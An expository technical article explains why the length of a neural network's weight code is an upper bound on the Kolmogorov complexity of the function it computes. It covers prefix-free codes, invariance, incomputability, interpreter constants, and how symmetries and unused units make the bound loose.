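# Weight description length as an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of a neural network's function

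## Networks as functions, codes for weights, and Kolmogorov complexity

A neural network is a computer program made up of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a long list of numbers, called weights, that those operations use. Training changes only the weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A network's weights, written out as bits, act as a program for the function the network computes, so the length of that bit string is an upper bound on the function's Kolmogorov complexity. This bound may be far above the true complexity, and some functions with very short programs cannot be represented by any short list of weights.

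### From weights to functions

A threshold unit with three weights takes two bits x₁ and x₂, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. With (w₁, w₂, b) = (1, 1, −1.5), it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is logical AND. If b is −0.5 instead, the same unit computes OR. The architecture, meaning the layout of units and connections, stays fixed, and each setting w of the weights picks out one function, f_w. The same is true of a large language model, which has billions of weights, takes text as input, and outputs a list of scores for the possible next pieces of text. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) likewise treat an architecture as a mapping from parameter settings to functions.

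Mathematically, a weight can be any real number, which may need infinitely many digits. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, commonly 16 or 32, so a million 16-bit weights form a string of 16 million bits. This finite length also matters for the theory. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, point out that there are uncountably many functions but only countably many finite strings, so no scheme can give every function its own finite description. Any function that runs on a computer is computable, so it does have a finite description, namely its program.

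With finite precision, rounding can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, so the same weights may give slightly different outputs on different hardware. A weight setting therefore defines a single function only if the arithmetic is fixed along with the architecture. Random sampling can also make the output vary. Suzuki and Wang handle this by making the random numbers a further input to the function, while Shaw and colleagues take the function to be the map from inputs to scores, before any sampling.

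Two weight settings compute the same function if their outputs agree exactly on every input in a stated set, the domain. Whether they agree can depend on the domain. On the four pairs of bits, the settings (1, 1, −1.5) and (1, 1, −1.2) both compute AND. If the unit also accepts fractions, they differ at the input (0.7, 0.7), where the weighted sum before adding b is 1.4, which is less than 1.5 but more than 1.2. The setting (2, 2, −3) agrees with (1, 1, −1.5) on every pair of real numbers, because it only doubles both sides of the comparison. A network that matches another on 99.9% of the domain computes a different function, even if the difference hardly matters in practice.

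### Codes that mark their own end

A weight code is a binary string from which a fixed procedure can recover a network's weights. If the architecture is not fixed in advance, the code must also describe it. L(w) is the length in bits of the code for the weights w.

If the architecture is fixed and every weight takes 16 bits, the simplest code lists the weights in order, and L(w) is 16 times the number of weights, whatever their values. A more compact code might use one bit for each weight that equals zero and more for each of the others. But when codewords have different lengths, the decoder needs a way to find where each one ends. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give an example in which every string is its own codeword. The message 0000 could then be 00 followed by 00, or 0 followed by 000, and the decoder has no way to determine which.

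A self-delimiting code, also called prefix-free, solves this problem because no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi describe one such code, which puts n ones and then a zero in front of a string of n bits. The string 101 becomes 1110101. A decoder counts three ones, reaches the zero, reads exactly three more bits and stops. If the string 0 comes next, its codeword is 100, and the message 1110101100 can be decoded in only one way.

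This more than doubles the length, to 2n + 1 bits. A shorter code applies the trick only to the number n, then appends the string unchanged, for a total of about n + 2 log₂ n + 1 bits. For the 16 million bits of the million-weight network, marking the end this way adds about 49 bits.

In a self-delimiting code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, which Gács (2021) proves in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*. A 10-bit codeword adds 1/1,024 to the sum, so short codewords for some weight settings mean longer ones for others. By the same inequality, a code that uses −log₂ α(w) bits for setting w corresponds to a probability distribution α over settings. Shaw and colleagues stress that any distribution over the weights can be used for the same architecture. L(w) therefore depends on both the weights and the code, and a value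 for it means little unless the code is specified.

### The shortest program for a string or a function

Kolmogorov complexity nearly removes the dependence on a particular code by allowing every code that a computer can decode. It is defined using a fixed universal machine U, which can run any program and whose programs are self-delimiting. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

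A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity, because a program needs only a loop of fixed size and the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits plus a few more to mark its end. The first 10,000 binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. Most strings do not, because there are too few short programs to print them all. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k of the n-bit strings has a program shorter than n − k bits. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million.

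The definition carries over to functions. A program for f receives an input x, for which it pays nothing, and must return f(x):

K(f) = the smallest length of a program p such that U(p, x) = f(x) for every x in the domain.

The program that determines a function's Kolmogorov complexity must work for all inputs, so a separate short program for each answer would not count. For functions with real-number outputs, Grünwald and Vitányi require the program to compute f(x) to any requested precision. Shaw and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that a network's scores are rational numbers, as they are on real hardware.

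The parity function shows how much two descriptions of the same function can differ in length. Parity takes n bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. A table can describe it by listing the answers with the inputs in counting order. For n = 3 the table is 01101001. In general it has 2ⁿ one-bit entries, so it takes 1,024 bits for n = 10 and over a billion for n = 30. A line of Python, `lambda x: sum(x) % 2`, can also describe parity by adding up the bits and taking the remainder after division by two. That line has 20 characters, or 160 bits at eight bits each, and it works for every n. The table is shorter up to n = 7, where it takes 128 bits, not counting a routine to look up the entries. The program is shorter from n = 8 on, and at n = 100 the table would need about 10³⁰ bits.

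The table is a valid program for parity, but a long one, and its length is only a very loose upper bound on parity's complexity. For most functions, though, the table is close to the shortest program. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions from n bits to one bit, and the counting argument for strings also applies to their tables. Among all functions on 10 bits, fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the 1,024-bit table. Parity and most functions with names are among the few that have much shorter programs.

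### What changes with the choice of machine

K(f) depends on the choice of universal machine U, just as the shortest program for a function can have different lengths in Python and Java. The invariance theorem limits this dependence: for any two universal machines, there is a constant C such that the complexities they assign to any object differ by at most C.

To prove this, suppose a Java program of length ℓ prints x. A fixed Lisp program can translate Java into Lisp and run the result. This translator followed by the Java program is a Lisp program for x, and its length is ℓ plus the length of the translator. So for every x, the complexity in Lisp exceeds the complexity in Java by at most the length of the translator. A translator from Lisp to Java gives the bound in the other direction. The same argument applies to programs that compute a function instead of printing a string. In Gács's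 version, the constant is twice the length of the string that describes the simulated machine, because an extra bit follows each bit of that string to mark where the string ends.

C does not depend on the object, but the theorem allows it to be large. Gács remarks that for every string, some universal machine that is equally legitimate under the definition assigns it complexity zero (his definition at that point does not require self-delimiting programs). Similarly, if a trained network's weights are built into the machine, a one-bit program is enough to run the network, but only because the bits have moved from the program to the machine. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore call a statement that one particular object has complexity exactly so many bits "not very meaningful". Statements about growth hold whichever universal machine is used. For example, the complexity of parity stays below a fixed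 number as n increases, while its table doubles with every added bit. A figure for a single network is meaningful only if the machine is simple and chosen before anyone looks at the network, and if the figure is large compared with the length of any plausible translator between machines.

### Upper bounds without lower bounds

To bound K(x) from above, one exhibits a program for x and counts its bits. There is even a mechanical way to improve such bounds, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sketches: run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and whenever one of them prints x, keep its length if it beats the record. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) puts this in terms of a time limit. The shortest description that finishes within t steps is something a computer can find, and its length can only fall as t grows, until it reaches the true complexity. (With t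 held fixed, this is time-limited complexity, which matters later for networks.)

We cannot tell when the upper bound on K(x) has reached its final value, because a shorter program may still be running, and it may print x after another trillion steps or never halt. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) shows that the approximation has no guaranteed speed of convergence. Functions are harder still, because although one can check a candidate program on every input of a finite domain, no finite number of tests establishes that two programs always agree on an infinite one. A weight code avoids this problem because the function it describes is defined as the one the network computes.

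No method can compute K directly, as Grünwald and Vitányi prove by contradiction. If a program for K existed, another program could take a number m, go through the strings in order, and output the first one whose complexity is at least m. This second program has some fixed length c, and writing m in self-delimiting form takes at most about 2 log₂ m bits, so the string it outputs has complexity at most about 2 log₂ m + c. For large enough m, this is less than m, which is a contradiction. If c = 1,000 and m = 2,000, for example, the string would have complexity at least 2,000 but a description of about 1,022 bits.

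A compressor gives upper bounds on complexity, but the same idea rules out even the much weaker aim of computing useful lower bounds. Gács proves that if a program outputs only numbers below the complexity of its input, those numbers never rise much above the program's length.

Mathematical proof is limited in the same way. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, studied how many bits of axioms a set of theorems requires. His incompleteness theorem applies to any formal theory whose theorems a program can list and which proves nothing false about complexity. For each such theory there is a number k such that the theory cannot prove "K(x) > k" for any string x, although the statement is true of all but finitely many strings. The proof considers a program that lists the theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) > k" and then prints that x. The program needs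 only enough bits to describe the theory and the number k. If k is larger than that total, the program would describe x in fewer than k bits, and the theorem would be false. Chaitin likened the argument to Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the least number that nobody can define in under twenty words" seems to define that number.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a numerical example of the theorem. Almost all 6,000-bit strings have complexity above 5,000, but ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, cannot prove this of any particular one. The exact threshold depends on both the machine and the axioms, and the example assumes a machine on which a program of fewer than 5,000 bits can list ZFC's theorems.

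The same argument applies to networks almost unchanged. If a theory proved "K(f_w) > k" for some weight setting w, a short program could search for that proof, read off w, and run the network. Suppose the function of the network with 16 million bits of weights has no program shorter than 15 million bits. On any ordinary machine, that figure is thousands of times the threshold for ZFC, so no proof from those axioms can establish it. Someone may still lower the upper bound by finding a shorter program. If nobody does, there may be no such program, or people may not have searched in the right place.

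## Why a short weight code bounds the function's complexity

A weight code becomes a complete program once a second program, the interpreter, stands in front of it. The interpreter decodes the weights, runs the network on an input x and returns the result. It is the same for every setting of the weights, so its length is a constant number of bits, c. The two pieces together are L(w) + c bits long, and the shortest program for the function cannot be longer than this one:

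K(f_w) ≤ L(w) + c.

### The proof step by step

We give the universal machine U, which defines K, a program made of the interpreter's c bits followed directly by the L(w) bits of the weight code.

1. U reads the interpreter, whose code is self-delimiting, so U can find its end without a separator.
2. The interpreter reads on from that point. The weight code also marks its own end, so the interpreter reads exactly L(w) bits and recovers w.
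3. The interpreter takes the input x, carries out the network's arithmetic, and outputs f_w(x).

The program does not depend on x, so it works for every input in the domain, as the definition of K(f) requires. With 16-bit weights, the threshold unit for AND has a 48-bit code, so K(AND) ≤ 48 + c. Changing b from −1.5 to −0.5 makes the unit compute OR, so K(OR) ≤ 48 + c, with the same c.

If the weight code does not mark its own end, the program must include the code's length before the code, which adds only a few dozen bits. The bound also covers only networks for which step 3 finishes on every input in the domain. A network that passes its input once through a fixed sequence of layers always finishes, but a looped network may run forever on some inputs.

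Nothing in the proof is specific to neural networks. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-Learning Gains of Turing Machines over Circuits and Neural Networks*, prove it for any interpreter at all, as a step towards estimating how many examples a learner needs. For them an interpreter φ is any Turing machine that takes a description h and an input x, both binary strings, and returns a bit. They write |f|_φ for the length of the shortest h from which φ computes f on every n-bit input. For each φ there is then a constant C such that

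|f|_U ≤ |f|_φ + C

for every n and every function f from n bits to one bit. The constant is the length of φ's own description, which their proof places in front of h. If φ runs neural networks, |f|_φ is the shortest weight code L*(f), and the same argument gives K(f) ≤ L*(f) + c. Decision trees and logic circuits have interpreters too, each with its own constant.

Pinon and colleagues call this the invariance theorem, and the argument is the same as for running Java programs in Lisp. Java and Lisp can each be translated into the other, so the shortest program for a function in one language is never much longer than the shortest in the other. An interpreter for ordinary layered networks, however, is not a universal machine. It cannot run an arbitrary program encoded as weights, so programs cannot always be translated back into weights, and the inequality holds in only one direction.

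The combined program is also fairly fast. Hennie and Stearns showed that a universal Turing machine can simulate t steps of another machine in at most a constant times t log t steps, and Pinon and colleagues use this result. So if the interpreter needs t steps to run the network, L(w) + c bounds the time-limited complexity of f for a limit of about t log t steps. This is stronger than the bound on K(f), because a time limit can only rule programs out. It also shows one reason L(w) + c can be well above K(f). The function may have a very short program that takes an enormous number of steps, and the existence of that program doesn't shorten the weight code of a fast network.

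### Weights with finitely many digits

The proof fails at step 2 if a weight has infinitely many digits that no program can generate. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) shows how much information such a weight can hold. The paper covers recurrent networks, in which the units' outputs feed back into the network at the next time step. Each unit computes a weighted sum and clips it to the range from 0 to 1.

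One construction uses a fixed network of about 1,000 units and puts all the information into the digits of one weight. That weight encodes a family of logic circuits, one for each input length. The construction writes each circuit with the digits 0, 2, 4 and 6, puts an 8 in front of it, and reads the whole infinite sequence as a single number in base 9. For example, a NOT gate that takes the second of three inputs becomes 022242. The network can then simulate the circuit that matches the length of its input.

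Every function on n bits has a circuit that computes it, so every yes-or-no question about strings has a family of circuits that answers it, even if no computer program can. Given exponential time, these networks can therefore recognise every set of strings. An uncomputable function has no program, so K(f) is infinite. There is no finite L(w) either, so the bound does not apply.

What a recurrent network can compute depends on how much information the digits of its weights carry. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) matches networks with integer weights to finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory, and those with rational weights to Turing machines, while arbitrary real weights go beyond both. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) further grades networks with real weights by the Kolmogorov complexity of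 those weights. An irrational weight can still have a finite code if a program can generate its digits. For example, the digits of 1/√2 never end or repeat, but a few lines of code can produce as many of them as the interpreter needs, and those lines can serve as the weight code.

Physical computers do not store infinitely many digits, and Siegelmann and Sontag accept that rational weights would give the same behaviour over any finite stretch of time. Only the long-run behaviour depends on the exact values. Maass (1997) proved a stronger result for networks without loops in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*. It applies to networks of constant depth whose activation functions (the functions that units apply to their weighted sums) consist of straight-line pieces. If the inputs are bits, one can replace arbitrary real weights with fractions whose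 number of bits grows only polynomially with the size of the network, without changing the function.

A single threshold unit with weights (√2, √2, −2) computes AND, because 2√2 − 2 is above zero and √2 − 2 is below it. The rational weights (1, 1, −1.5) also compute AND. Each of the four inputs puts one linear inequality on the weights, and if such a system has a real solution, it also has a rational one of limited size. In deeper networks the weights multiply each other, so the conditions are no longer linear, and most of Maass's work is transforming them into linear ones.

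The restriction on activation functions is necessary. Maass cites a construction by Eduardo Sontag in which a smooth, steadily increasing activation function lets a network of size two compute any function of n bits, given large enough weights. The number of weights therefore cannot replace L(w) in the bound, because a few weights can encode all of a function's outputs.

Only the weights have to be short, because the interpreter reads them from the code. It computes the intermediate values itself, so those can be any length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, limits the weights to a fixed finite set of values and uses exact fractions everywhere else.

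### Counting the architecture and fixing the arithmetic

The interpreter also needs the network's architecture, which specifies which numbers to multiply and in what layout. If all the networks being discussed share the same architecture, its description is part of c. If someone chooses the architecture to suit the task, the choice carries information and belongs in the weight code. Picking one of 1,000 layouts from a list agreed in advance takes only 10 bits, but describing an arbitrary wiring diagram can take more bits than the weights.

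Pinon and colleagues include all of the network's wiring in the code length. Their code gives the number of inputs and the number of nodes, then lists each node's operation and the nodes that feed it. Each weight is also a node, one that always outputs the same number. In a network with |A| nodes, identifying the two nodes that feed each node takes about 2 log₂ |A| bits per node for the connections alone.

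For a looped transformer, which applies one block of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) repeatedly, Musat reduces the layout to a small part of the total code length. He first removes every unit whose incoming weights are all zero. The layer sizes then cannot exceed the number of remaining non-zero weights by more than two, so they take few bits to record. Most of the code records the positions of the non-zero weights. With a million of them, each position takes about 20 bits, or 20 million bits in total, and the interpreter's length adds only a lower-order term. This calculation is one half of Musat's proof that weight size and program length are equivalent for such networks.

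The arithmetic needs the same care, because rounding can make the same weights and input produce different outputs. Suppose a threshold unit has weights 2048, 1 and 1, bias b = −2048, and three inputs equal to 1. The standard 16-bit floating-point format cannot store 2049 and rounds it to 2048. A chip that adds from left to right therefore still has 2048 after adding each 1, and subtracting 2048 leaves 0, so the unit outputs 0. A chip that adds the two ones first gets 2, then 2050, which the format can store. Subtracting 2048 then leaves 2, so the unit outputs 1.

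In the model of Pinon and colleagues, rounding and the order of operations cannot make the same weights compute different functions. Each operation is a fixed function from d-bit strings to d-bit strings, so its definition includes the rounding, and the wiring diagram fixes the order. For a network on real hardware, the interpreter has to reproduce the chip's rounding and its order of additions, which makes c larger but doesn't change L(w). If the order varies from run to run, one can fix one order or treat the order as a further input, as Suzuki and Wang do with random numbers. One can also use exact arithmetic, which may define a slightly different function from the same weights. The bound holds for that function too, with the constant of its own interpreter.

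### How large the constant is

In Python, an interpreter for a plain layered network fits in perhaps 400 characters, or 3,200 bits, if the universal machine has Python's arithmetic built in. An interpreter written as a bare Turing machine takes more bits. In the one-tape code of Pinon and colleagues, a machine with 1,000 states and 2,000 rules takes 82,012 bits, nearly all of which encode the rules, at 40 bits each.

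For the AND unit, the bound is useless with either interpreter. The weights take 48 bits and the interpreter at least 60 times as many, while a direct program for AND is far shorter than both. For the network with 16 million bits of weights, c hardly matters, because the Python interpreter adds 0.02% and the Turing machine about 0.5%. The constant also doesn't affect how fast the bound grows, because the same interpreter works for networks of every size. For instance, if L(w) for a family of functions grows in proportion to n, then K(f) grows at most in proportion to n.

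L(w) can also be small only because c is large, just as a universal machine can have a network's weights built into it. Suppose a company slightly adjusts a large trained model for a new task. A code that lists only the adjustments may be very short, but its interpreter has to contain the original model, so c is billions of bits.

### A true bound that is 500 times too weak

Even with every premise in place and a small constant, the bound may give no information. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one output bit. They drew its weights at random, up to ten billion times, to find out which functions come up most often. Counting one bias (the number b in the threshold unit) for each unit, the network has the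 following parameters:

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 7 × 40 = 280 | 40 | 320 |
| First to second hidden layer | 40 × 40 = 1,600 | 40 | 1,640 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Whole network | 1,920 | 81 | 2,001 |

At 32 bits each, the 2,001 parameters take 64,032 bits, so K(f) ≤ 64,032 + c for every function the network can compute. But a table of the function's outputs for all seven-bit inputs takes only 128 bits, so K(f) ≤ 128 + c′, where c′ is the length of a short program that looks up entries. This second bound holds for every function on seven bits, however it is computed. The bound from the weight code is also valid, but it is about 500 times larger, ignoring the constants.

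Even if the weights were stored more coarsely, at one bit per parameter, the code would be almost 16 times as long as the table. To match the table, it would have to average 0.064 bits per parameter. The code gets longer if it also has to describe the wiring. The node-by-node code of Pinon and colleagues uses a separate node for every weight, multiplication and addition, so the same network has 5,929 nodes at 60 bits each, or about 356,000 bits.

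Unusually, we can put a lower limit on the slack in this example without knowing K(f). K(f) is at most 128 + c′, so the slack L(w) − K(f) is at least 63,904 − c′ for every setting of the weights. The slack is slightly larger for the simplest functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions on seven bits, and most of those have no program much shorter than the table. They compared the functions with measures that don't use the weights, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

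The bound is this weak because the domain is so small. If the two hidden layers stay at 40 units each, a network with n input bits has a code of 1,280n + 55,072 bits. Each new input adds only 40 weights to the code but doubles the size of the table.

| Input bits | Weight code (bits) | Answer table (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64,032 | 128 |
| 16 | 75,552 | 65,536 |
| 17 | 76,832 | 131,072 |
| 30 | 93,472 | 1,073,741,824 |

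With 17 or more inputs, the weights are a shorter description of the function than its table. At 30 inputs, the function has a program less than a ten-thousandth as long as its table, which is true of very few functions on 30 bits. Networks that take images or text have domains so large that nobody could write out the table, so even a weight code of billions of bits restricts the function substantially. The code's length may still be far above K(f).

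### Complex functions need long codes

Read in the other direction, the inequality becomes a lower bound on weights:

L(w) ≥ K(f) − c for every w that computes f.

If a function has no short program, it has no short weight code either, no matter how someone trains or compresses the network. A different architecture can only change c. All but one in a million Boolean functions of 30 bits have complexity of at least 2³⁰ − 20 bits, where 2³⁰ is the length of the function's truth table. A network that computes one of them needs at least 2³⁰ − 20 − c bits of weights, which is about 33.5 million weights at 32 bits each if c is small.

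This is a statement about most functions. To apply it to a particular function, we would need to prove a lower bound on that function's complexity, and Chaitin's theorem rules out proving any large lower bound. The statement also requires the network to compute f exactly, because a network that makes even a few errors may compute a much simpler function.

Suzuki and Wang prove a version that allows for errors. They call an explanation of an AI system completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute, to any desired precision, the probability Q(y|x) that the system gives answer y to input x. A weight code meets this definition if the fixed program is the interpreter. These probabilities can be used to encode the answer y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, so more likely answers have shorter codewords. The explanation followed by this codeword is a program that produces y from x. Their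 combined length therefore cannot be much smaller than the complexity of y given x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x.

Suppose the correct answers in some task have an average complexity of 10,000 bits given their inputs, and a model encodes them in 2,000 bits on average. Then any complete description of the model takes at least about 8,000 bits, up to a logarithmic term and a constant. Only a model that predicts worse can have a shorter description. Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of computing the complexity of real answers in practice. They hypothesize that tasks such as writing text have no short solution, based on the weak evidence that nobody wrote a program that did it well until large language models arrived.

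## Why one function has many weight settings, with short and long codes

The slack has two parts:

L(w) − K(f) = [L(w) − L\*(f)] + [L\*(f) − K(f)].

L\*(f) is the length of the shortest weight code among all settings that compute exactly f. The first bracket is how much shorter the code could be with other weights for the same function, and the second is what remains even with the shortest code.

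For example, the threshold settings (1, 1, −1.5) and (0.8173, 0.9046, −1.2291) both compute AND on pairs of bits. Not counting signs and decimal points, a code that writes out decimal digits needs 4 digits for the first setting and 15 for the second, which is 11 more for the same function.

L\*(f) depends on the code and the family of networks, so the size of each bracket does too. If the architecture is fixed and every weight takes 32 bits, all weight settings have codes of the same length, so the first bracket is zero and the second contains all the slack. The first bracket can be positive only if some settings have shorter codes than others, for instance because zeros take fewer bits or because the code can describe a smaller network.

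### Reordering and rescaling

The order of the units in a hidden layer doesn't affect the function. If two units swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same sum, at least in exact arithmetic. A layer of 40 units has up to 40! equivalent orders, and recording one of them takes log₂(40!), or about 159 bits. An encoder can save these bits by sorting the units first, say by bias, because only one of the 40! orders is sorted.

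For the network with two hidden layers of 40 units that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied, this saves 2 log₂(40!), or about 318 bits. That is 0.5% of the 64,032 bits in its code, so reordering explains very little of the slack. The share is even smaller in wide layers. At 16 bits per weight, a layer of 4,096 units with 4,096 inputs has about 268 million bits of incoming weights. The order of its units accounts for about 43,000 of those bits, or 0.016%.

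Some activation functions allow other changes. The hyperbolic tangent satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the sign of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. This makes one bit per unit redundant.

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling its bias and incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights then leaves the network's function unchanged. With real numbers, any positive factor works, so every ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent weight settings. In floating-point arithmetic, only powers of two generally avoid rounding. The 32-bit format can represent about 250 of them, so the choice of scale accounts for at most about 8 bits per unit. For 80 units, that is 640 bits, or 1% of the code.

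*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) builds on Sussmann's 1992 theorem on tanh networks with one hidden layer. For almost all weight settings, exchanging units and reversing their signs gives every setting of the same size that computes the same function. A layer of h units then has h! × 2ʰ equivalent settings, so specifying a particular one wastes 199 bits when there are 40 units. Settings with redundant units are the exceptions and can waste far more.

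### Unused units and a constant function with a long code

If a ReLU network's inputs are between 0 and 1, any unit with only negative incoming weights and a negative bias always outputs 0, so its outgoing weights can be any numbers. In the network with two layers of 40 units, a unit in the first layer has 7 incoming weights, a bias and 40 outgoing weights, which take 1,536 bits. One inactive unit therefore wastes almost five times as many bits as the order of all 80 units does.

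Active units can also cancel each other. If two units have the same bias and incoming weights, and their outgoing weights are 3 and −3, their contributions always add up to zero. Their shared incoming weights can therefore have any number of digits without affecting the output.

Unused weights can make the gap between a network's weight description length and its function's Kolmogorov complexity as large as we like. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, and each bit of its million 16-bit incoming weights is set by a coin toss. If all the outgoing weights are 0 and the output bias is 5, the network returns 5 for every input. It computes the same function as the Python program `lambda x: 5`, which has 11 characters, or 88 bits, while its weight code has more than 16 million bits.

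Lossless compression would not give a short code, because it has to restore the weights exactly, including those that do nothing. Very few random strings can be produced by a program much shorter than the string, so the weights almost certainly have very high Kolmogorov complexity, even though the function they compute has almost none. Getting a short code requires changing the weights, for example by setting all the incoming weights to 0.

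The length of a network's code is only an upper bound on the complexity of its function, so a long code doesn't show that the function is complex. This is true even if the code is the shortest possible for those weights, because another weight setting may compute the same function and have a shorter code.

The code can get longer while the function gets simpler. Suppose someone trains ten copies of a network on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and averages their outputs. Together the ten copies form one larger network, whose weight code is about ten times as long. But according to *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, averaging almost always lowers the expected complexity of the function, because it counteracts random information that enters each copy during training. This is plausible if the outputs are read to limited precision,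 but at full precision the average still depends on the starting weights of all ten copies.

### Random values left over from the start of training

Training normally starts from random weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. If a weight has no effect on the network's output for any of those examples, gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value, unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights towards zero.

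*Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) describes a single linear unit that receives 100 bits and should count the ones, which requires every weight to be 1. The unit has only three training examples. If an input is 0 in all three, its weight gets no gradient. If the examples are random bits, this happens to about 12 of the 100 weights.

Whether the leftover values add to the slack depends on the domain. If the domain contains only the three training inputs, the 12 weights are unused, and we could set them to 0 without changing the function. If it contains all strings of 100 bits, the unit returns one of the leftover values whenever the corresponding input is the only one switched on. The random digits are then part of the function and raise both K(f) and L(w). So we can't conclude from random digits in the weights alone that the same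 function has a shorter code.

### Exact reduction with one hidden layer

For one type of network, a fast algorithm finds all the redundant units. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies tanh networks with one hidden layer, which compute

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h).

He looks for the smallest number of hidden units that can compute exactly the same function, which he calls the rank of the setting. (He also calls the process lossless compression, although it preserves the function and not the weights. "Exact reduction" avoids the confusion.)

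Sussmann showed that a network of this type has more units than it needs only if at least one of four conditions holds. A unit may have an outgoing weight of zero, or it may have an incoming weight of zero, which makes its output constant. Two units may also have the same incoming weight and bias, or the same ones with opposite signs. The following network with d = 0.5 has examples of all four:

| Unit | a | b | c | Contribution |
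|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 tanh(x + 0.5) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | tanh(x + 0.5) |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −3 tanh(x + 0.5) |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 tanh(1), about 0.533 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The algorithm first adds the constant from unit 4 to the output bias d. It then merges units 1, 2 and 3, which match up to sign, into one unit with outgoing weight 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. Finally, it removes the merged unit and unit 5, since both have outgoing weight zero. Only the constant 1.033 remains, so the rank is 0. By Sussmann's theorem, the algorithm always reaches the minimum. Sorting the units to find the matches takes most of the time, so the running time is proportional to at most h log h.

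The rank counts units, but L\*(f) counts bits, and a smaller network gives a shorter code for exactly the same function only if the code can represent the new weights exactly. In the example, the new output bias is 0.5 + 0.7 tanh(1), which has infinitely many digits. A code with 16 bits per weight has to round it, so the rounded network computes a slightly different function.

Reducible settings also have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never satisfy any of the four conditions. Farrugia-Roberts notes that training does not pick weights at random, and he cites a 2021 study by Casper and colleagues, who found many units with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks. They could remove these units with little effect on performance, but doing so may have changed the function, so this is evidence about lossy compression.

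The algorithm in Farrugia-Roberts's paper on functional equivalence turns each weight setting into a standard form by removing redundancies, reversing signs until all remaining incoming weights are positive, and sorting the units. Two settings compute the same function exactly when their standard forms agree. The paper also proves that if a setting has redundant units, all the equivalent settings of the same size form a single connected set. If half the units would be enough, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two of these settings, and the function stays the same along it. Such a path can lead from weights with a few digits each to weights with thousands of digits each.

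Finding a reducible setting near a given one is much harder. Farrugia-Roberts allows every weight to change by up to a small amount ε and asks how low the rank can go. This problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty is in grouping the units. Suppose three units have the same incoming weight and biases 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and ε = 0.1. Changing the outer two biases to 0.6 makes all three units match. Farrugia-Roberts's faster, approximate algorithm starts a group at 0.5 and adds the unit at 0.6, but 0.7 is too far from 0.5 to join, so the result is two groups. With thousands of units, each described by two numbers, the best grouping may be hard to find. The proof relies on specially constructed networks, though, and he expects that practical cases may be easier.

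### Exact reduction with more layers

With more than one hidden layer, it can be hard even to tell whether two networks compute the same function. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves this for ReLU networks whose inputs are real numbers. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the network that outputs their difference always returns 0. An algorithm can check this in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer, but the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two up. A single input on which two networks disagree proves that they differ, but no known method can always quickly find such an input or rule one out.

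The proofs encode a difficult problem in a network. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. For k = 3, one can build a network whose largest output is 6 if such vertices exist and at most 5 if they don't. One more ReLU subtracts 5.5 from that output and returns the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The final network computes the constant 0 exactly when the graph has no such vertices.

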